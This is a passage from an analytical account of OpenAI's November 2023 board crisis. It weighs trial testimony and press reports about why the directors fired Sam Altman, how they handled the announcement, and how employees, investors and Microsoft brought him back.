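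Toner's "we" refers to the outside directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board and worked at OpenAI, so at least some directors must have known about the launch. Another outside director, Shivon Zilis, has also criticised the company for launching without telling the board, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Zilis is a useful second witness because she left the board months before the firing and did not vote on it. But she is hardly neutral, since she is the mother of four of Musk's children, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) notes.

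The episode is weak evidence of dishonesty, because nobody has accused Altman of saying anything false about the launch. Directors of most companies don't expect to hear about every product in advance. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" built on a model from its existing GPT-3.5 series, and few people at the company expected it to become famous within days. OpenAI did not respond when Hetzner asked for comment on Toner's claims.

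The complaint is stronger as one about oversight. The nonprofit directors' job was to judge whether the company was acting in the interests of humanity, and they had no chance to discuss what turned out to be its most consequential release. But a majority of the board could have told Altman that it wanted notice of every public launch, and after ChatGPT it had good reason to.

### The startup fund

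OpenAI's $175 million Startup Fund invested in young companies building products with AI. In Hagey's account, the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the fund, which meant OpenAI's investors would not receive any of its profits. Altman responded that he did not benefit from it.

He and the directors could both be right. People sometimes hold the legal title to a fund for convenience while someone else receives the gains. If that was the case here, Altman's fault was failing to explain an unusual arrangement. But the arrangement mattered more at OpenAI than at an ordinary company, because the board could not apply its limits on directors' financial stakes without knowing what its members owned. Altman also made a point of saying in public that he had no shares in OpenAI, and a fund in his name was bound to look worse because it came as a surprise.

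Of the complaints, the one about the fund's ownership has the least to do with safety. It is also the easiest to check, because ownership is a matter of record. But the records can't show whether Altman ever mentioned it to the board, or whether some of the directors had not been paying attention.

### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. Hetzner reports that Altman was furious and wanted her off the board.

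This was not an unreasonable thing to want. Sutskever, who voted with Toner to fire Altman weeks later, testified that he found the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He remembered that the paper praised Anthropic, but not what it had criticized about OpenAI. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave, and supported the idea at least at one point. If a director of a car company published a paper saying that a rival's brakes were better, her colleagues would probably have the same conversation. An academic who researches AI policy might reply that OpenAI knew what her job was when it appointed her.

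Toner said in 2024 that Altman "started lying to other board members" to get her removed. McCauley testified, as TechCrunch also reported, that Altman made it appear to another director that she wanted Toner to go when she did not. That director was most likely Sutskever, since he is the one known to have discussed the matter with Altman.

McCauley's opinion was especially valuable to Altman because he needed four votes to remove Toner. He and Brockman could perhaps count on Sutskever, but unless Toner voted against herself, the fourth vote had to come from McCauley or D'Angelo. A director who heard that McCauley had already agreed might well have concluded that the matter was settled. Toner might have concluded the same, and could then have resigned without a vote.

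The evidence for this is fairly good, but part of it is second-hand. McCauley knows what she said to Altman, but she knows what he said to the other director only because somebody told her. Altman could also have misread her. If she told him that the paper was unfortunate, or merely failed to defend it, he might have taken that as agreement because he wanted it. His general defence that there was a misunderstanding is more believable here than it is for the GPT-4 features, although it requires him to have been careless about another person's vote on a colleague's future.

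At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, tried a different approach and asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and about its link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever knew only vaguely of Toner's connection. The questions implied that Toner favoured a competitor. That may help explain why Altman took the paper as a hostile act, but it has no bearing on whether he told the truth about McCauley.

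The dispute also gave Toner a personal interest in the outcome, because Altman had recently been trying to remove her from the board when she voted to fire him. She has said that the board was "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him" when the dispute happened, and if so, it did not start the process. McCauley and D'Angelo also voted to fire Altman, and he was not known to be seeking their removal. Still, it is easy to see why Altman's supporters thought Toner was retaliating.

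The alleged lie about McCauley may also have persuaded the other directors more than the earlier episodes had. They could check it by talking to one another, whereas Toner had to get records from the company Altman ran to find out what the DSB had approved. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 7 May 2026 the jury watched recorded testimony from a former director, almost certainly McCauley, who had firsthand knowledge of that alleged lie. The testimony described a "toxic culture of lying" that Altman had fostered, a much harsher phrase than "not consistently candid".

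### Trust or safety

Three weeks after the firing, Toner told The Wall Street Journal that it had been about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune. She had already written on X that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

Toner had a motive for emphasising candour, since it helped her answer the charge that the directors had panicked about AI. The investor Vinod Khosla was blaming the affair on their "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement with many members who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. But she gave the same explanation in the 2024 interview and then under oath, long after the pressure of that December had passed. Murati's remark that her own criticism was entirely about management also supports Toner's account.

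The explanation fits Sutskever less well. He had raised alarms about Altman's lack of attention to the risks of AI, as Fortune (2024) reported, and he doubted that Altman should be in charge of AGI. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley themselves argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, because self-governance could not "reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They based this on their experience at OpenAI, which suggests that they did not think Altman's honesty was the only problem there.

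These episodes only partly support the article's suggestion that Altman took shortcuts on safety. Only in the Indian trial did a model clearly reach the public before the DSB had approved it, and in that case Microsoft deployed the model and a critic of OpenAI thought the risk was small. GPT-4 Turbo may have gone through the DSB or may not have needed to. For the GPT-4 features, the evidence is of a false statement about a review, which Toner caught by asking for the records.

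There is better evidence that Altman gave people wrong or incomplete information about safety, and for these directors that was nearly as serious. They had no laboratory or safety staff of their own. If Altman's account of the DSB's decisions was unreliable, they could not have known whether OpenAI was taking shortcuts.

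## How the board fired Altman

By the autumn of 2023, the three independent directors no longer trusted what Altman told them, and Sutskever wanted him gone. They needed a majority of the board to act, and the four of them had only recently formed one.

### The votes

In his deposition, Sutskever said he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." That happened when Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left in quick succession. He could not remember who had left or why.

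OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any director by signing a written consent, without holding a meeting or giving warning.

| Board | Seats | Votes needed | Votes held by Sutskever and the independent directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| November 2023, before the firing | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| If Altman had first removed Toner | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| After the four removed Altman and Brockman | 4 | 3 | 4 |

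Firing Altman took the votes of all four directors. Appointing a new director also took four votes, and Altman could count on three at most, so he could not protect himself by adding friends to the board. Once he and Brockman were off the board, the independent directors had a majority without Sutskever, and they kept it when he changed sides three days later.

Altman had helped bring about one of the departures. In February 2023, as word spread that Musk was starting an AI company, Altman told Zilis that she had to leave. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that some directors had already wanted her gone, but she had kept her seat because Sutskever, Altman and Brockman trusted her.

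Zilis might not have protected Altman in November, though. She testified that the first concern she raised about him inside OpenAI was the unannounced launch of ChatGPT. She also disliked a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She was testifying for Musk, and may have sounded more critical than she would have in 2023.

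The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), thought the three seats stayed empty because both sides knew a new director could decide who controlled the company. On this theory, when Altman tried to remove Toner over her paper, he was seeking a majority that he could have used to appoint more allies.

Gwern was inferring this from outside, but it fits the vote count if Sutskever stayed loyal. With Toner gone, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had three of the five votes. Sutskever could also have formed a majority with D'Angelo and McCauley, so his vote would have decided the matter. If Altman was counting on him, he had misjudged his chief scientist.

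### Thursday and Friday

The four directors did not work closely together. Sutskever had not spoken to Toner often in 2023 before he approached her about Altman, and he saw McCauley about as often as the board met. Neither woman attended every meeting in person. Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's complaints had considerably advanced the board's own concerns (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

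Field reports that on Thursday 16 November, all four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They kept it from Altman and from Brockman, the board's chairman.

Altman was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix when he joined a video call at noon on Friday. Every director except Brockman was on the call, and Sutskever told Altman he was being fired, according to an account Brockman posted that night, which Fortune (2023) reported.

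Altman testified in 2026 that he was completely shocked. He recalled warning the directors that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and telling them, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it," according to Lopatto (2026). They answered that it was too late to stop it. Altman had two and a half years to refine this account, and it makes him look calm and far-sighted. Still, his warning was correct, and the directors' answer was odd because they had chosen the timing.

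Sutskever told Brockman by video call within half an hour, and the announcement followed soon after. It described Brockman as "stepping down as chairman", which sounded voluntary, but the directors had removed him from the board without consulting him. They would have outvoted him four to one, but they may have worried that he would pass on their discussions to Altman.

They also wanted him to stay at the company and report to the new chief executive, but he resigned that day. It is hard to see why they expected him to stay when they had just dismissed his closest ally without his knowledge.

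The directors had better reason to expect help from Murati, since she had supplied so much of the evidence. But Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought that Murati's own support would legitimize it, and that she was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind."

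That is partly fair. Murati worked with OpenAI's staff every day, and telling them that she had taken serious complaints to the board would probably have counted for more than anything the outside directors could say. But the directors were relying on her to defend the decision, and should have made sure she would before announcing it.

Microsoft had even less time to prepare. The Wealth Advisor reports that Nadella testified he learned of the firing when someone pulled him out of a meeting. He thought a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

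The directors did not need Microsoft's permission, and if they had consulted Nadella a day earlier, Altman might have heard about it by that evening. Calling Nadella while Sutskever was talking to Altman would have been much less risky, and the directors could have explained their reasons to OpenAI's main source of money and computing power before Altman gave his side.

### "Not consistently candid"

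The board announced that it had made its decision after a "deliberative review process", in which it concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors said this had made it harder for them to do their job and that they no longer had confidence in him.

The board's statement that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" was carefully worded. A lack of candour can mean lying or merely leaving things out, so the directors did not have to show that Altman had meant to deceive them. "Consistently" allows that he was sometimes candid. The statement mentions only his communications with the board, which leaves out most of Sutskever's memo, since that was largely about how Altman treated his executives. It is quite an accurate summary of what Toner and her colleagues said about the GPT-4 features and the startup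 fund.

The announcement was terrible, though. Companies usually use bland language when a chief executive leaves, even after a well-known fight. Because the board publicly questioned Altman's honesty, it seemed to have discovered something dreadful, and people who had never heard of the Deployment Safety Board could imagine anything. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog post written that day, said the news sounded like "something really bad" and that it was unclear whether Brockman was involved or had merely disagreed with the others.

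Microsoft had similar fears. Its first concern was whether the firing involved financial misconduct, fraud, a security risk or an ethical violation, according to The American Bazaar. Nadella called Brockman, Altman's closest ally, to ask whether something terrible had happened, and Brockman said no.

OpenAI's employees soon read in an internal memo that malfeasance was not the reason either. No one has shown otherwise, but the directors had publicly accused Altman in language strong enough to suggest a scandal, and they gave employees neither evidence of one nor a more ordinary explanation.

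### Why they gave no examples

The directors told at least one person why they had fired Altman. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted him that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Yet Robertson and colleagues reported that she testified the directors had not been transparent about the firing or followed "a process that could be trusted". Perhaps they explained themselves to her too late, or she did not think their reasons were good enough.

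At one meeting after the firing, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain their decision or resign, and said the whole executive team would otherwise quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. On Sunday the board issued a second statement, barely more informative than the first, blaming Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency". Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on the statement.

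The directors probably stayed silent partly because much of their evidence came from Murati. Publishing her screenshots would have exposed an executive who had confided in them and whom they had just put in charge. Toner complained under oath that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered. If the directors were relying on Murati to disclose this, they had no way to give their account when she declined.

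The directors may also have worried about being sued. A vague statement about candour is much harder to challenge than a specific accusation of lying, and Altman wondered in his texts to Murati whether the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. No single episode would have looked serious enough to justify firing the head of such a prominent company, and a long list of small ones is difficult to explain to hundreds of angry people in an afternoon.

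These are understandable reasons for withholding some of the evidence, but not all of it. The directors could have described the GPT-4 features and the startup fund without mentioning Murati. Altman would have disputed their account, and many employees would have found the examples disappointingly small, but Nadella would have known he was not dealing with fraud.

The directors gave no explanation, so other people supplied their own. At 7.31 on Sunday morning Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Nadella and others about why the board had acted. Internal Tech Emails later published the email from the trial record. The directors could not win Nadella over because they would not give him their reasons. The Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI* reports his testimony that he never got "a specific answer" from the board.

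Investors were already angry by Saturday, when Fortune (2023) reported that the cause of the firing was still unclear. Farrow told Remnick in the WNYC Studios interview that Altman used the vagueness to win investors over, telling them in effect that the board had fired him for some "vaporous thing". The employees who signed the letter to the board also attacked "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". Because nobody had told them what Altman was supposed to have lied about, they did not have to decide whether he had lied.

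### The judgments on the process

Murati and Sutskever had given the directors the evidence for firing Altman, but they were also among the people most critical of how the directors handled it. Murati did not trust the process, and Sutskever, who had signed the document, testified that the process was "rushed". When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he answered that the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

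The process was rushed in the sense that nobody seems to have prepared for what would happen after the vote. Sutskever had been thinking about firing Altman for a year, but he had spent that time waiting for enough votes. According to ABC7 News, he told the jury that the attempt had been a "Hail Mary", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

He also badly misjudged how the staff would react. In Hagey's account, he expected employees to cheer. He corrected this in his deposition, saying he had not thought they would "feel strongly either way". His version is, if anything, more worrying, because a board that expects indifference has even less reason to prepare for a bad reaction than one that expects cheering.

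Nadella called the affair "amateur city". He was not neutral, since Musk was suing Microsoft too, and looking like a bewildered partner helped Microsoft defend itself against the charge that it had too much control over OpenAI. But his complaint that the directors never gave him a clear reason matches what Murati and others said, and there is no sign that the directors gave him one.

Farrow, whose article is mostly about Altman's faults, agrees with the critics on this point. He told Remnick that the old board had not performed well strategically and that there was "not a lot of transparency". This makes his account more believable, because a reporter trying to vindicate the directors would have been tempted to blame the whole failure on Altman's skill at maneuvering.

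The directors say in their defence that Altman would have stopped them if he had known what was coming. They were probably right, because they needed Sutskever's support, and he changed his mind under pressure within days. If Altman had found out on Wednesday, the vote might never have happened.

But this justifies secrecy only before the vote. By Thursday evening all four had signed, and Altman could no longer prevent his dismissal by winning over one director. They could have used the weekend to write down their reasons, find out whether Murati would stand by them, and hire someone to deal with the press. A leak would have been embarrassing, but hardly worse than what happened. They seem to have rushed everything after the vote out of the same fear of Altman that had made them careful about the vote itself.

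An outside investigation before the vote would have been harder to arrange, because lawyers would have had to interview people who worked for Altman, and he would probably have heard about it quickly. The directors could instead have suspended him during an investigation, but the same angry employees and investors would have backed him, and the board would have had to defend itself before deciding whether to fire him. A suspension would at least have been easier to reverse without everyone concluding that one side had won.

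### Other explanations for the firing

The directors' silence also left room for more dramatic theories. On 22 November 2023, as Altman was returning, news reports linked the firing to an OpenAI research project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). The model could reportedly solve grade-school mathematics problems, which people at the company took as a sign of progress towards machines that could reason. According to the reports, staff had warned the board about the project shortly before the firing.

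There is no good evidence that Q* caused the firing. Toner's complaints go back to 2022, Sutskever's were about lying and management, and Farrow and Marantz found no smoking gun in the memos. Researchers may well have been worried about Q*, and it may have made Sutskever feel more urgency. The story probably spread partly because a frightening discovery would explain both the secrecy and the hurry.

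Another early explanation was that Altman was moving too fast. Fortune (2023) cited a New York Times report that Sutskever thought Altman was rushing products to market without considering the risks. This is closer to the truth, at least for Sutskever. The New Yorker article connects the two motives. Farrow described the firing as a test of whether people who build such a powerful technology should meet a higher standard of honesty than ordinary executives. Some of the directors probably saw it that way, though this description makes the decision sound tidier than it was.

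The accounts also differ over who started the effort to remove Altman. Marantz told Remnick that Sutskever lost faith in Altman and began to rally the board against him, which matches Toner's testimony. According to the summary of Hagey's earlier account, Murati took her doubts to directors, and she, Toner and Sutskever all began documenting Altman's behaviour. Hagey's version fits better with how much of the evidence came from Murati and with the complaints Toner already had. Sutskever's approach to the board may have turned several people's private doubts into a plan.

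Nadella suspected a more personal motive and testified that there may have been some "jealousies". According to 2023 reports, Altman reduced Sutskever's role that October, shortly before the firing, and the memo's complaint about Pachocki involved the same struggle over who would run research. Sutskever may well have resented the change. But by his own account he had wanted Altman out since at least the autumn of 2022, so the demotion could have affected when he acted but could not have given him the idea.

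## The campaign that brought Altman back

Altman had no chance to fight the board's vote, which was over by noon on Friday. But whether he stayed fired depended on OpenAI's employees, its investors and Microsoft, all of whom he knew far better than the independent directors did.

### The house in San Francisco

After the firing, Altman went home to San Francisco and gathered people to help him get his job back. In Farrow and Marantz's account, they included Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, along with lawyers and former staff. Lapowsky writes in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Lehane had worked in the Clinton White House and helped Airbnb defeat local housing rules. Lehane calls himself a "master of disaster" and later took on OpenAI's political battles.

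Lehane encouraged Altman to be active on social media. Altman had already posted on Friday that he had loved his time at OpenAI. A post like that makes a fired executive look gracious without requiring him to discuss whether he misled anybody. Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. It is hard to say how much difference that made, but much of the news that weekend came from unnamed sources, and readers could not tell which details had come from Altman's house.

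Lawyers and publicists would do most of this for any executive fired so publicly. A more troubling allegation, reported by Farrow and Marantz, is that Altman told Murati, then the interim chief executive, that his team was doing "opposition research" on her and on the people who had removed him. The term comes from political campaigns, where it means searching an opponent's past for damaging material. Altman says he does not remember saying this.

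Altman's answer is weaker than a denial, though people do forget what they say in a crisis. The account presumably comes from Murati or someone she told, and she was no longer on good terms with him when the reporters were working on the story. He also needed her help that weekend, which makes an open threat seem reckless. He may have meant to warn her about what his allies were doing. But anyone who heard this from a man trying to get his job back would probably have taken it as a threat.

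At the trial, Altman said that during these days he had been in a "fog of war" and did not know what was going on, and that he had been willing to run back into a burning building to save the company, according to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026). He may well have felt that way, and he could have been both bewildered and well organised. But his testimony makes the return sound like a rescue, while Farrow and Marantz describe a campaign in which Altman had professional help and insisted several times that every director who had supported his removal should resign.

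### Investors and the share sale

Farrow partly attributes Altman's return to his appeals to investors. He told Remnick in the WNYC Studios interview that he and Marantz "get inside of those rooms" and show how the conversations went. The investors needed little persuading. The Information reported that Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital tried to get Altman reinstated, and Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft and Thrive Capital did too.

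None of them had a vote on OpenAI's board, but they had money that its employees were expecting. Thrive was about to lead a tender offer, in which employees could sell their shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Shares in a private company are otherwise hard to sell, so for many employees this was the first good chance to turn years of work into cash. Earlier deals under Altman had roughly tripled the company's valuation, so employees who had held shares since before that rise could hope to sell them for about three times their earlier value.

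The firing put the sale at risk, along with a possible second sale for early investors, as The Information also reported. Thrive had agreed to a price for a company that Altman ran, and nobody would pay the same for one whose staff were walking out. Employees could work this out even without a threat from Thrive, and the longer the dispute lasted, the less likely they were to be paid.

The sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI but little reason to leave with him, since the deal would be worth little if most of them resigned. They stood to gain the most if they threatened to leave and the board gave in before they had to. Money may not have been decisive, since many employees admired Altman and many were angry about how the board had treated him. But it probably mattered, and the sale went ahead after he returned.

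Farrow thinks Altman was also persuading people in these conversations that a cautious approach to safety no longer had a place in a race with so much money at stake. The conversations may have had that effect in the long run, but it probably explains little about the weekend itself. Investors were watching an $86 billion valuation disappear, which was reason enough to want the chief executive back.

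The pressure soon led the directors to discuss Altman's return, which The Verge reported on Saturday. They agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a deal. By then, investors had drawn up a list of possible new directors. Altman was reportedly ambivalent about returning and wanted big changes, including a new board.

Bloomberg News reported another condition, that the board clear Altman of wrongdoing. The directors would have found this especially hard to accept. They could resign and still believe they had been right about him, but clearing him meant withdrawing the only reason they had given for firing him.

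### Murati in the middle

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati, who was running the company on the board's authority, was using her position to try to reverse Altman's firing. She, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap were pressing for a new board, according to Bloomberg News. She also intended to rehire Altman and Brockman, and had discussed this with D'Angelo.

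She was also texting Altman. During a tense meeting about his future that he could not attend, he asked her, "can you indicate directionally good or bad", and added that Nadella and others were anxious. She replied, "Directionally very bad." The Ringer quotes the exchange from the trial exhibits, and the phrase became the trial's most popular joke. Ortutay and O'Brien quote another of her answers, "Sam this is very bad."

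The messages help explain why the directors were losing. Altman was getting news about the meeting from the person they had put in charge, while OpenAI's largest investor waited to hear from him. The directors had no comparable source among Altman's advisers. They had kept their deliberations completely private until the vote, but were now struggling to do so.

The texts alone don't support calling this a betrayal, as some of Altman's critics would because Murati had given Sutskever so much of his evidence. Her message was short and discouraging, and someone trying to settle a dispute has to talk to both sides. She was also responsible for a company she believed was close to collapse. The texts don't show whether the directors knew how much she was telling Altman, but D'Angelo knew she wanted him back, so the board can't have been wholly unaware of her sympathies.

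Her two roles conflicted. Telling employees about her complaints against Altman might have helped the board, but as interim chief executive she was trying to stop them from leaving, and the quickest way to do that was to bring him back. Her choice was defensible if she thought OpenAI had only days left.

### Emmett Shear

By Sunday night the directors had stopped relying on Murati. They still had the power to appoint a chief executive, and they looked for one who would not immediately hand the company back to Altman. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned them down, but Emmett Shear accepted.

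Choosing an outsider had some logic. Shear owed Altman nothing, and the independent investigation he promised could have given the directors what they most needed, a credible account of why they had acted. Shear also said that he wanted to keep selling OpenAI's products and that the board supported this, which makes it harder to believe that the directors had fired Altman to stop the company's commercial work.

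But OpenAI's employees had spent the weekend expecting Altman to return, and they now had their third chief executive in three days. Most of them had probably never met him. Dozens announced that they were resigning. A 30-day investigation would finish too late to help a company that might have no staff by the end of the week.

### The call with Anthropic

According to Sutskever's deposition, the directors had also considered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He testified that Toner told the other directors about it on a call on Saturday, or possibly Sunday. Another call followed, with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic.

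Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea on that call but raised practical obstacles, and the talks went no further. He did not know what the obstacles were. He had been "very unhappy" about the proposal, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he could say only that he did not want it. He remembered the other directors as a lot more supportive, Toner most of all. At the trial, he said more mildly that he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company, according to Reuters.

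A merger with Anthropic could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI, as Drew notes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Amodei had left OpenAI three years earlier after concluding that Altman was its main problem. Plenty of people at OpenAI disliked Anthropic, and to them it would have looked as though the board was giving the company to its rival.

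It matters who first suggested the merger. Palazzolo reported that OpenAI's board did, while Sutskever testified that he did not know. After the court released his deposition, Toner disputed the account on social media, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The institute's summary says Sutskever named her as the person who suggested the merger, which goes further than his testimony.

Anthropic does not appear to have published its own account. According to reports from 2023, Amodei turned the board down, which is a less eager response than Sutskever remembered. Both could be accurate, since people can be excited by an idea on a call and decide an hour later that it is impossible. Sutskever was on the call and was testifying under oath. But he was recalling a brief conversation from two years earlier, about a plan he hated, so his ranking of who was most eager deserves less trust than his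 statement that the call took place.

A merger would probably have been difficult because the two companies had different investors, with contracts that nobody could rewrite over a weekend. If Microsoft's 2019 veto over mergers still applied, the directors would also have needed consent from Microsoft, which was already working to bring Altman back.

Merging with a competitor was less strange to these directors than it would be to most boards, because the Charter committed OpenAI to helping a safer project that was ahead of it. But Anthropic was not ahead in 2023, and employees threatening to leave over Altman's firing would hardly have stayed to work for Amodei. The directors seem to have wanted a principled way out and to have given little thought to whether anyone would follow them.

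### "Consistent with the mission"

In a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives said that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever said in his deposition that Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and that she put it even more directly, but he did not give her exact words.

The remark is defensible as a statement about OpenAI's purpose. The directors' duty was to humanity, so a director who believed that OpenAI had become dangerous could not treat its survival as the goal. Sutskever testified that he too could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

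Sutskever's distinction is the important one. Toner needed a reason to think that OpenAI's destruction would fit the mission in November 2023, which is harder to show than that it could ever do so. The likely result at the time was that the same researchers would build the same systems at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss anybody, and it is hard to see how that would have been safer.

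Toner may not have been recommending it. The executives were telling the directors that they had no choice, and people often reject the other side's premise without accepting the conclusion that seems to follow. Toner also said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. A director hearing such things could reasonably want to insist that her duty was to the mission and not to the company's share price.

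But it was an awful answer to give frightened employees, and a very useful one for Altman's supporters. The board had told the employees very little about why it had fired Altman, and now they heard that one of its members could accept the end of the company.

### Microsoft's offer

Nadella's announcement on Monday made the end of OpenAI seem quite possible. Microsoft would hire Altman to run a new AI research group, and Brockman would join him, along with Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry, three researchers who had resigned after the firing. Other employees could follow.

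The offer made a mass resignation a more credible threat. An employee who resigned alone would lose a salary and colleagues and barely hurt the company, but several hundred resigning together could ruin it. For that to happen, each of them had to believe that the others would leave too and that they would all have jobs afterwards. Microsoft offered the jobs and the computers, and Altman would be there. It also had a contract for much of OpenAI's existing technology, so they might not have had to start again from nothing.

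Altman also gained, because he no longer had to accept whatever the directors offered. The directors risked being left with full legal control of an organisation that had hardly any staff.

It is less clear whether Microsoft wanted to take in 700 people. Hiring them would have been expensive and slow, and OpenAI's customers might not have waited. Nadella testified that the hiring plans were contingency plans and denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. According to ABC7 News, he said Microsoft had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Nadella had been in close communication with Altman and was "instrumental in his reinstatement".

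These accounts differ less than they appear to. By Monday, bringing Altman back was the surest way to stabilise OpenAI, and Nadella did not have to demand his return, only to make the alternative worse for the directors. Microsoft was a defendant, so he had good reason to play down his role in court, but the evidence can be explained without a secret plan. Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI, which seemed to be falling apart, and it arranged to keep the staff however the dispute ended.

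### The employees' letter

In the letter to the board, OpenAI's employees demanded that the directors resign and threatened to leave for Microsoft if they did not. The usual final count is 745 signatures from about 770 employees, or roughly 97 percent. Other reports give "more than 700", partly because employees kept signing while reporters were writing about the letter. By either count, the directors would have been left with a few dozen staff at most if everyone who signed had quit.

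Rosie Campbell, the former employee who criticised the GPT-4 test in India, testified at the trial that signing the letter did not always mean trusting Altman. Employees could sign because the board had handled the firing badly, because a damaged OpenAI with a nonprofit in charge still seemed better than moving everyone to Microsoft, or because they wanted to protect the share sale.

Employees were also under pressure to sign. Toner said in her 2024 interview that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had a reason to discount the letter, which demanded her resignation, but the point does not depend entirely on her word. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, anyone who held out was taking a risk, because Altman would probably be back within days and the missing names would be easy to spot.

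Unwilling signers alone could not account for the 97 percent of employees who signed the letter, and many clearly wanted Altman back. The letter is strong evidence that the staff wanted the board's decision reversed, but much weaker evidence that they thought Altman was honest. The signers never had to carry out their threat to move to Microsoft, so nobody knows how many of the 745 would have gone, and the directors could not find out without risking the whole company.

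### Why Sutskever changed sides

The most surprising signatory was Sutskever, who sat on the board whose resignation the letter demanded. On Friday he had defended the firing at an all-staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. He signed the letter on Monday and apologised publicly for his part in the board's actions.

Sutskever testified that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about plans such as Microsoft's proposal to absorb OpenAI's staff into a new subsidiary, as Reuters reported. That is surprising so soon after the firing, but it fits with his expectation that employees would not feel strongly about it. By Sunday The Verge was reporting that Altman had Sutskever's support for a return, so Sutskever had probably begun to waver before the letter was written.

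He told the court that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. He still stood by the memos in 2026, which supports his account, because he would hardly have done so if he had come to believe that Altman was honest. He seems to have kept his opinion of Altman but changed his mind about the consequences of acting on it.

In the deposition, Musk's lawyer, Molo, suggested a less flattering motive by asking whether Sutskever had been worried about losing his stake in OpenAI that Saturday. Sutskever said he had not been, and his own lawyer then stopped him from saying how much the stake had been worth. It was certainly worth a fortune, and few people can be sure that so much money doesn't affect them. Still, he had put it at risk by voting to fire Altman, which a man mainly concerned with his shares would not have done.

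The talks with Anthropic may also have influenced Sutskever. Within two days of the vote, he had learned that the other directors were open to a merger he strongly opposed, and he could not block it alone. If OpenAI was going to end up under Amodei or inside Microsoft, Altman's return may have looked like the only way to keep it as it was. Sutskever has not said this, but it would explain why he moved so fast.

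Sutskever's reversal badly damaged the independent directors' case, though they kept their majority. He was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and the staff respected his scientific judgment more than any other director's. If he now regretted the decision, it was very hard for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo to tell employees that they would understand it if they knew what the board knew.

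### The bargain on Tuesday

By Tuesday the independent directors had run out of alternatives. Almost the entire staff had rejected them, Anthropic had dropped out, and Shear had nobody to run the company with. But the directors could still legally refuse to leave, which gave them bargaining power. Altman needed their signatures to get OpenAI back intact, and he plainly preferred that to starting over at Microsoft.

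The board secured terms that Altman disliked. He and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and he agreed to an investigation of his conduct. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, although Altman had demanded that all the directors leave. Altman was unhappy with the three-man board he had accepted. That evening he texted Microsoft's executives, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", according to GeekWire's report on the trial exhibits.

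A few months later, Altman gave his own explanation on a podcast, and Musk's lawyers later played the clip to the jury. He said the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice, it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. He was right, but he left out how hard he and his allies had worked to undo the board's decision.

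## The new board and the review it commissioned

The settlement gave Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo the power to dismiss Altman. Taylor and Summers also took charge of the inquiry into whether the old board had been right to fire him, so how they got their seats matters.

### Names by text message

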